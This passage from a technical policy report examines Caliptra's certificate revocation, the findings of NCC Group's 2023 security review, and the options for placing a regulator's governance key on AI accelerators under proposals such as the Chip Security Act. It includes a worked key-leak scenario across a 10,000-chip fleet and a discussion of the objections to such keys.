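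Nobody can renew the factory identity, and its certificate expires on December 31, 9999, so waiting for expiry isn't a practical remedy after a theft. CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors run an online service where verifiers can check whether a factory certificate is still valid, and include the service's address in the certificate.

Local identities have no such service, so owners rely on their own lists or revoke a certificate further up the chain. Revoking one chip's factory certificate affects only that chip, while revoking the vendor's certificate authority affects every chip it has certified.

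An owner can gain more control by using its own certificate authority to issue and revoke a certificate for the local identity. Caliptra doesn't produce a certificate signing request for that identity, so the owner has to develop its own procedure for issuing the certificate.

The vendor or the owner can limit the lifetime of the FMC key's certificate by setting dates in the firmware header. A vendor could set an expiry date to push operators toward newer firmware, but the owner's dates take precedence, so an owner could override it with a later one. The ROM's list of firmware checks doesn't include the expiry date, so it matters only to verifiers that check it.

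Trust in a factory certificate also depends on how the vendor issued it. The chip sends its new public key to the vendor's certificate authority in a signing request. In version 1.0, an attacker inside the supply chain could submit a request with their own key and receive a genuine certificate for a fake chip. In version 2.1, the chip uses a vendor secret to add an HMAC to the request, so the vendor can detect a substitution. This protects the certificate only if the factory checks the HMAC and the attacker doesn't know the secret.

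### The 2023 review by NCC Group

All of these checks depend on Caliptra's code measuring and signing correctly. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to examine that code in August and September 2023, before the release of version 1.0. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes the review, which covered the ROM, the FMC and the runtime firmware. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on it, with access to the source code. The circuits were outside the formal scope, though the reviewers briefly examined the elliptic-curve hardware and found none of the common mistakes they checked for.

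The review produced 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. Eleven concerned the part of the runtime firmware that manages leaf keys.

One of the high-risk flaws could make a genuine chip fail attestation, and an attacker could trigger it deliberately. The runtime firmware arranges measurements in a tree and derives a leaf key from each branch. Adding a branch could change a setting in the parent record, which would also change the key of a neighboring branch. If this happened after a component had received its certificate, Caliptra would sign the verifier's random number with a key other than the one in the certificate.

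The other high-risk flaw was in the ROM. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the SoC, so a malicious SoC could interfere while the ROM was checking firmware, and the ROM could then approve a clean image but load a malicious one. The attestation would probably have described the clean image, because the ROM records the hash it has just checked.

The reviewers recommended fixing the immediate flaw and also removing the SoC's access to that circuit. According to CHIPS Alliance's change list for runtime version 2.0, other parts of the chip can no longer access the circuit's registers.

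Kisliakov and colleagues also found a buffer overflow in the code that logs measurements, which they rated low-risk, and a timing leak that could expose the handles that components use to refer to their branches. They retested the code in October and reported that the developers had correctly fixed every finding, but their table of results shows that the developers instead accepted the risk of one informational finding, about handles staying the same after an error.

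Some of the report's broader concerns still matter for a verifier. Caliptra's software defenses against glitching covered only parts of the ROM and didn't protect reads from fuses and registers. The reviewers suggested reading important values several times at random intervals and adding sensors that detect abnormal voltage or current. A glitch while the ROM reads a revocation mask would be especially hard for a verifier to detect, because the attestation doesn't include the mask.

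The reviewers also pointed out that the SoC component that loads Caliptra's firmware runs before Caliptra can measure anything. They concluded that the chip's measurements start with this component, not with Caliptra. This still applies in passive mode. In subsystem mode, Caliptra's ROM fetches its own firmware but still receives the fuse values from the MCU's ROM.

The review doesn't cover code that the project wrote later, including the MCU's firmware, subsystem mode and the ML-DSA certificates. Saarinen's tests in 2025 covered the ML-DSA circuit but not the attestation code around it. A buyer of a 2.x chip should ask for an independent review of the exact ROM and runtime release on the chip, and of the vendor's own code for delivering fuse values and attestations.

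## What the design implies for governance keys on AI accelerators

A governance key is a signing key held by an outside authority, such as a regulator or a treaty body, whose approval a chip would require. Caliptra has no dedicated place for one. Its ROM checks signatures only from the vendor and the owner, so an authority would have to take over some of their keys, rely on firmware they sign, or wait for a new generation of chips.

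### Which accelerators contain Caliptra

Several chip makers have committed to Caliptra, but their commitments cover whole product families and don't name a particular AI accelerator. A specification on CHIPS Alliance's site calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, meaning that planned products in those families are due to include it. In 2022, SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft were aiming for 2024, with AMD to follow soon after. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* says Nvidia helped design Caliptra, but the "committed intercept" statement doesn't mention Nvidia's products.

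| Company | Announced | Still to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Caliptra in its own cloud chips | Which of its TPU accelerators, if any |
| Microsoft | Caliptra in its own cloud chips | Which of its Maia accelerators, if any |
| AMD | Caliptra in its server chips | Which of its Instinct accelerators, if any |
| Nvidia | Part in the design and governance of the project | Which of its GPUs, if any |

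A chip can have secure boot and cryptographic attestation without Caliptra, so product announcements that describe only these general features don't show whether a chip uses it. For example, AMD (2026) advertises secure boot for its Instinct MI400 accelerators, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports cryptographic attestation on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs.

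These statements don't establish whether any accelerator now on sale contains Caliptra. An authority that wants to rely on Caliptra needs the maker to confirm, for each model, that the chip contains it, which Caliptra version it uses, and whether it runs in passive or subsystem mode.

### What Caliptra's developers wanted

The CHIPS Alliance specification for Caliptra concentrates on supply-chain security, and Caliptra's developers did not design it for regulation. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), which summarizes its security review of Caliptra, lists the main uses as protecting firmware from tampering, authorizing updates, and supporting secure configuration and lifecycle state changes.

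The project also resists additions. Bryan Kelly of Microsoft told SemiAnalysis that good security technologies often get worse because managers add other functions inside the secure boundary, and that he wanted to keep Caliptra "very clean and lean". CHIPS Alliance intends chip makers to adopt the reference code unmodified. A proposal to add a regulator's key would have to overcome this policy as well as any political objections.

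### What governance proposals ask for

At least one governance proposal names Caliptra. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to verify compliance with rules on large AI training runs by having every AI chip log traces of its use. Each chip needs a permanent ID, a reliable way to boot only signed firmware, and protection against key theft, because a thief could use the keys to fake the logs. The paper recommends open-source roots of trust such as Caliptra and OpenTitan because a government that distrusts the chip's designer could check the design for backdoors.

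*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists Caliptra in its bibliography, along with several earlier governance proposals. These include Petrie's 2024 paper on offline licensing and a RAND report by Kulp and colleagues on hardware mechanisms that could exempt chips from export controls. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid license from a regulator. The chip checks the license's signature itself, so it doesn't need a network connection, and in Petrie's version the scheme runs in firmware. Flexible guarantees are a more general idea, in which the rules a chip enforces can change after it has shipped.

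These proposals place different demands on a key.

| Request | What the authority has to sign | What a Caliptra chip could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Nothing | Attestation of the firmware that writes the logs |
| Proof of location | Nothing | A signed reply to a server's challenge |
| Offline licensing | Each license | A license check in the MCU's firmware |
| Approval of firmware | Each firmware release | Existing vendor or owner signature checks |

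Only the last two need a governance key. US legislation in 2026 has concentrated on location.

### The Chip Security Act in late 2026

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on March 26 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. At the time of Eastland's report, however, negotiators hadn't released the final text and both chambers still had to vote.

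The most detailed version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House defense bill in June. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including on-site audits, periodic confirmation from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, and ping-based location checks.

In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Caliptra could provide the signature, because it already signs random numbers for verifiers. Slow signing would only make the chip look farther away than it is. But someone who extracts the signing key could use it on another machine near the server to make a smuggled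 chip appear to be in the right place.

None of this requires a governance key. Huizenga's text states that nothing in the section directs the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) It also doesn't direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, and it exempts chips in the United States.

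The original Chip Security Act bill would have had the government study ways to verify a chip's workload or to change what the chip can do, by slowing it down or with a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The study of changing a chip's functionality had been dropped by June 2026. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) contains the language on kill switches. As worded, the exclusion limits what the act orders the Secretary to do but doesn't prohibit kill switches. A separate clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers.

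### What a firmware signature can control

Caliptra's ROM checks signatures when firmware loads, so a governance key could determine which firmware starts but not how the chip is used afterward, including which AI models it trains.

Refusing to sign the next release doesn't stop a chip either, because the chip can keep running the last one that the authority signed.

An authority that wants ongoing control would have to approve only firmware that enforces a limit, such as a license check that requires monthly renewal. The governance key would then prevent anyone from replacing this firmware with a version without the limit. How well it does so depends on where the key sits.

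### A key in a vendor slot

If a vendor keeps the keys in slots 0 to 2 and gives the authority both keys in slot 3, one elliptic-curve and one post-quantum, the authority can sign firmware in the vendor's place but can't block the vendor's releases. The vendor can still sign its next release with the slot 0 keys, and the ROM will accept it because any one valid key of each type is enough.

This arrangement weakens control. If the authority's two keys leak, an operator can use them to sign firmware that lacks the license check, add its own owner signatures and run the result without the vendor's help.

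The authority could get a veto if someone burned the revocation bits for slots 0 to 2, leaving only slot 3 valid. But the authority could then sign without the vendor, and the chip would have no reserve keys.

Dividing the keys by algorithm works better. The ROM requires both of the vendor's signatures but doesn't record who holds either private key. The vendor could keep all the elliptic-curve keys and have the authority generate all the post-quantum keys. Every release would then need a signature from each party, with no change to the ROM.

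The authority and the vendor have to arrange this before the vendor burns the hash of its keys into the fuses. The authority needs the keys in every post-quantum slot, because the vendor could sign alone if it controlled even one. The authority also needs the vendor's post-quantum manifest key. Otherwise, after one endorsement, the vendor could sign new lists of firmware for the rest of the chip without asking the authority again.

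Dividing the keys weakens the protection the two algorithms normally give. If a quantum computer breaks elliptic-curve signatures, anyone who has the authority's post-quantum key can forge the vendor's half, so the authority could approve firmware the vendor has never seen.

A chip with the Caliptra Subsystem can also hold 16 lists of vendor keys. A vendor could put the shared list in position 0 and a list of its own keys in position 1, then switch to position 1 after the authority's inspection. Because attestation covers only the keys in use, the authority would have to examine all 16 positions at the factory and make sure nobody can fill the empty ones later.

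### The authority as owner

If the authority holds the owner keys and the chip has an owner hash, the ROM rejects any new firmware that lacks the authority's signatures. This gives the authority a veto over new firmware without affecting the vendor's keys. But Caliptra recognizes only one owner, so the authority takes the operator's place. A cloud provider would have to ask the authority to sign every update, including urgent security fixes. It would also lose its own protection against an intruder who installs an old release that the vendor and the authority have both signed.

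The operator and the authority could share the owner role by again dividing the keys by algorithm, with one holding the elliptic-curve key and the other the post-quantum key. Both would have to sign every release. But the owner has only one key of each type, and replacing either changes the owner hash.

On chips with device ownership transfer, the authority would also need the lock key. An operator that kept the lock key could unlock the chip, install its own signing key and remove the authority. If the authority has the lock key, the operator can't resell the chip without the authority's permission. The vendor may still be able to use its recovery keys to remove the authority, as it can remove any owner.

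This placement suits rented or leased accelerators best, because the operator already expects someone else to have rights over the machine. It suits a treaty less well, since a country would have to accept a foreign or international body as the cryptographic owner of its data centers.

### A check in the MCU's firmware or the SoC manifest

In subsystem mode, the vendor can write a license check into the MCU's firmware. Before loading the firmware for the accelerator's computing units, the MCU would look for a license signed by the authority. The check could include an expiry date, a limit on use or a list of permitted customers. The vendor could add this check to chips already in service.

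The disadvantage is that the vendor and the owner can remove the check in the next release, because they control the signatures on the MCU's firmware. An operator may also be able to return to an older release that lacks the check until someone raises the manifest's SVN. The authority could insist on holding one of the manifest keys, but the vendor can endorse a new key at any time.

The law could require the vendor to keep the check, and attestation would help enforce that requirement. Removing the check changes the hash of the MCU's firmware, so a verifier that knows the approved hashes would notice. Attestation can't prevent a violation, however, because a vendor in a country that leaves the agreement could sign different firmware.

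Combining the check with divided vendor keys would fix this problem. Caliptra's firmware and the endorsement of the SoC manifest would both need the authority's signature, so the vendor alone couldn't release MCU firmware that lacks the check. This is the strongest arrangement that the existing ROM allows, and it still depends on preparation at the factory.

### A third required signature

A cleaner solution would add the authority as a third signer, with its own key hash and revocation mask in the fuses, and leave the vendor's and owner's roles unchanged.

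The authority's two public keys and two signatures would add only 7,412 bytes if the format reserved the same space for them as it does for the owner's, increasing the preamble from 16,588 to 24,000 bytes. The ROM would also have to verify two more signatures at each cold boot, which takes far less than a second.

But the change affects nearly every part of the design. Caliptra would need new registers for the authority's hash and mask, new fields in the fuse map and new ROM code. Signing tools, attestation records and hitless updates would also have to change, and no update could add all this to a finished chip.

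The project's technical committee would also have to agree to the change. Under the three-quarters rule that CHIPS Alliance describes, any two of the four founding companies could block it. Because the code is open source, a government could pay for a modified version, but it would have to maintain and review that version separately.

The table compares the placements, assuming that the chip uses subsystem mode.

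| Placement | Can the authority block new firmware? | Who could get around it | Can existing chips use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keys in one vendor slot | No | The vendor, with another slot | Only with an unused list position |
| All post-quantum vendor keys | Yes | The vendor, if it can switch to another list | Only with an unused list position |
| Owner keys | Yes, with an owner hash | Anyone who can unlock the chip or override its owner | Often, with the operator's cooperation |
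| License check in MCU firmware | Only while the check remains | The vendor and the owner together | Yes |
| Third required signature | Yes | Depends on the new design | No |

### A leaked key in a fleet of 10,000 chips

The following case uses the second placement. A vendor has sold 10,000 accelerators with the Caliptra Subsystem. It holds the elliptic-curve vendor keys, and an international authority holds the four ML-DSA vendor keys. The MCU's firmware contains a license check. Three operators own the chips:

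- Operator A has 8,000 chips and cooperates with the authority.
- Operator B has 1,500 chips and refuses updates.
- Operator C has 500 chips in a facility with no outside network connection.

If someone copies the authority's ML-DSA key for slot 0, they can't sign firmware with it alone, because the vendor's elliptic-curve signature is still necessary. But the authority loses its veto, because the vendor, or anyone who steals the vendor's key, could use the copied key to release firmware without the license check.

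The authority can announce that the key is no longer valid, but the chips have no built-in way to receive that announcement. The change has to travel with a firmware update:

1. The authority takes its slot 1 key out of storage. It changes the post-quantum slot number in the current release from 0 to 1 and signs the new header.
2. The vendor signs the same header with its elliptic-curve key, which can stay in slot 0. The authority and the vendor also endorse the SoC manifest again, and each operator adds its owner signatures.
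3. The operators install the release and restart their chips from power-off.
4. On each chip, the MCU's firmware confirms that the chip has booted from ML-DSA slot 1, then burns bit 0 in the ML-DSA revocation mask.
5. After another restart from power-off, the ROM rejects everything signed with the leaked key.

Step 2 lets the vendor delay the replacement, even though the vendor gains the most from the leak. To reduce this risk, the authority could have the vendor sign a standby release for slot 1 in advance. The operators would still have to sign it, but the vendor couldn't delay the move to the new key.

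### Who authorizes the fuse write

Caliptra leaves the authorization of fuse writes to the vendor, so the parties would have to agree on a rule before the chips ship. If only the operator can start the write, the operator can ignore a key leak. If the authority can order the write with a signature, it needs a separate key for signing those orders.

A revocation order should have limited power. If an order could burn any bit, someone who stole the revocation key could disable all four ML-DSA keys and, if the last slot is revocable, the chips themselves. The MCU's firmware could instead accept orders only for slots numbered below the one used at boot. A chip that booted from slot 1 would then let the authority revoke slot 0 but not slots 1, 2 or 3, so a stolen revocation key couldn't stop the chip or use up its reserve keys.

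The firmware could also burn the old bit automatically after a successful boot from the new slot, as in step 4. This saves a separate order but rules out going back if the new release is faulty. Operator A might prefer to run the release for a week before allowing the write.

### Operators that refuse updates or stay offline

Operator B does nothing, and its 1,500 chips keep running the old release. Each chip still accepts the leaked key because its mask is blank. Running the old release doesn't give operator B unrestricted use of the chips, because that release also contains the license check.

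| What operator B can get | What it can run |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | The old release, with its license check |
| The leaked ML-DSA key | The same, because the vendor's signature is missing |
| The leaked key and the vendor's help | Firmware without the check |
| The leaked key and a stolen vendor key | Firmware without the check |

If the authority had held both keys in one vendor slot, the leak of that pair would have been enough by itself.

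Operator C's chips are in the same condition, though perhaps for innocent reasons. Caliptra can check firmware without a network, so the chips never have to contact anyone. Someone has to bring the new release into the facility and restart the machines, and neither the authority nor the vendor can force this from outside.

Even a better update system wouldn't solve this problem. According to the CHIPS Alliance specification, "a physical adversary can trivially nullify any recovery or update capabilities", wherever a designer puts them. Operator B can disconnect a cable, block writes to the firmware storage, or cut the voltage that the fuses need for programming. Caliptra's threat model also excludes attacks that open the chip's package. An ordinary data-center operator has little reason to attempt one, but a government trying to escape a treaty might.

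Licenses that expire would put pressure on both operators. If the old firmware needs a new license every month, the authority can refuse to issue one until the chip has moved to slot 1. This fails if the leaked key also signs licenses, because the thief can then issue them to every chip that still trusts that key. The authority should therefore sign firmware and licenses with separate keys, stored in different places.

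An offline chip also has to record which licenses it has used. Ordinary flash memory isn't enough, because the operator could copy its contents and restore them later. A vendor could reserve 128 fuses and burn one for each license. At one license a month, the fuses would last 10 years and 8 months. The chip would also need to keep track of the time left on a license when the power goes off, or require a new one at every cold boot. Caliptra's reference fuse map has no field for this purpose.

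### How many replacements remain

After this leak, the authority uses slot 1 and has slots 2 and 3 in reserve. It can replace the key twice more, but it cannot safely revoke the last key, in slot 3.

Other choices would have given the authority more or fewer replacements over the life of the chip.

| Location of the governance key | Replacements | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA vendor keys, one list | 3 | Four slots |
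| LMS vendor keys, one list | 31, or 15 with two copies of each revocation bit | 32 slots |
| ML-DSA vendor keys, 16 lists | 63 | 64 slots and a reliable way to switch lists |
| Owner hash in ordinary fuses | None, unless the platform offers a method | One pair of keys |
| Owner hash in an ownership record | 63 | One of 128 fuses for the first lock and two for each replacement |
| License key inside the MCU's firmware | Up to 128 | One SVN step to block each old release |

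LMS looks attractive here because an authority signs few releases, but a treaty body with several signing sites might struggle to track which one-time keys it has used.

### What an inspector can verify

Unless the vendor has added the revocation masks to the attestation, an inspector needs a physical test to find out whether slot 0 is disabled on one of operator A's chips.

The inspector could install a genuine old release signed with the key in slot 0 and restart the chip from power-off. If the chip boots, it still accepts the leaked key. If it doesn't boot, the inspector should read the error code, because the chip would also reject the old release if the release's SVN were below the chip's minimum. The inspector needs trusted equipment to load the release and read the result, since the operator controls the server board's management component. The inspector should also check the chip's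 identity before and after the test, so that nobody can substitute a different machine.

Testing all 8,000 chips would be disruptive, but a random sample can reveal a large failure. If 1 percent of the chips, or 80, still accept the leaked key, a sample of 100 has about a 37 percent chance of missing all of them. A sample of 300 reduces that chance to about 5 percent. The sample has to come from the whole fleet, and the operator must not know in advance which machines the inspector will choose.

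The inspector also has to know that the fleet contains 8,000 chips, because even a perfect revocation test can't check a chip that isn't on the inspector's list. Huizenga's text would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record each exported chip's location and user. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be mandatory because it could later help to verify a treaty. Rehman, who reports having no legal experience, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could move chips before the auditors arrive.

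Operator B can refuse the test or deny entry. The inspector can then report that those 1,500 chips are unverified, and any penalty has to come from law, trade restrictions or the refusal of new licenses.

### Objections and replies

Opponents of chip controls worry that an authority would abuse its power. A government might withhold signatures to pressure a foreign company during an unrelated dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that rushing complex and unproven security features into law could undermine global trust in American chips, and the bill it criticizes is much milder than a governance key.

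Caliptra limits this kind of abuse to some extent, because old firmware keeps running even if the authority refuses to sign new firmware. The authority could freeze a chip at its current release but couldn't turn it off. Freezing is still harmful if that release has a security flaw. A treaty body could also require approval from several members, such as three out of five, before its signing device produces a signature. Neither safeguard helps much once the firmware contains a license check, because the authority can shut down every chip that depends on licenses by no longer issuing them.

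Mass disablement could also come from an attacker rather than the authority. The rule restricting revocation orders to lower-numbered slots would protect the chips against a stolen revocation key, but not against malicious firmware with valid signatures, which could burn any fuse the hardware leaves open. The vendor's existing keys already create this danger, so a governance key adds to it only if the authority can sign without the vendor.

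In a 2025 blog post, Nvidia argued that kill switches create single points of failure and would be useful to hackers. How far this applies depends on whether the chip requires the authority's signature in addition to the vendor's or accepts it as a substitute. Assume for illustration that each party has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking its key and a separate 1 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign. If these events are independent and the owner's signatures are left aside, the yearly risks are:

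| Required approval | Someone can forge firmware | Nobody can release new firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor only | 1% | 1% |
| Vendor or authority | About 2% | 0.01% |
| Vendor and authority | 0.01% | About 2% |

Joint approval therefore makes forgery harder but adds another way for chips to miss a security update. Nvidia's objection is strongest against a substitute key, which doubles the number of keys an attacker could steal, and against a license system, in which losing one authority could stop the whole fleet. It is weaker against joint approval, because an attacker can't install anything with a stolen governance key alone.

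The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that mandatory chip mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities. Caliptra's history supports this concern, since the 2023 review found two high-risk flaws in code that security specialists had written for a narrow purpose. More code for licenses, clocks and remote orders would bring more flaws. Measuring the revocation masks would add much less code, and a mistake in that code would be less likely to stop a chip from booting.

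The feasibility of such mechanisms is also in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. The conversation was about tracking a chip's location, so it isn't evidence that a license system would withstand an operator determined to bypass it.

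Nvidia has since expanded a system that monitors chips without controlling them. Its Fleet Intelligence software reports the location and condition of GPUs but can't disable them, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Jacobs considered it a weak defense against smuggling because customers could decline to install it. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the software mandatory for neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will add physical inspections but hasn't disclosed any penalties.

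This approach avoids most objections to a governance key, since a stolen monitoring credential can't stop a data center. But an operator that wants to hide its chips can turn off the software, and Nvidia would know only that the reports had stopped.
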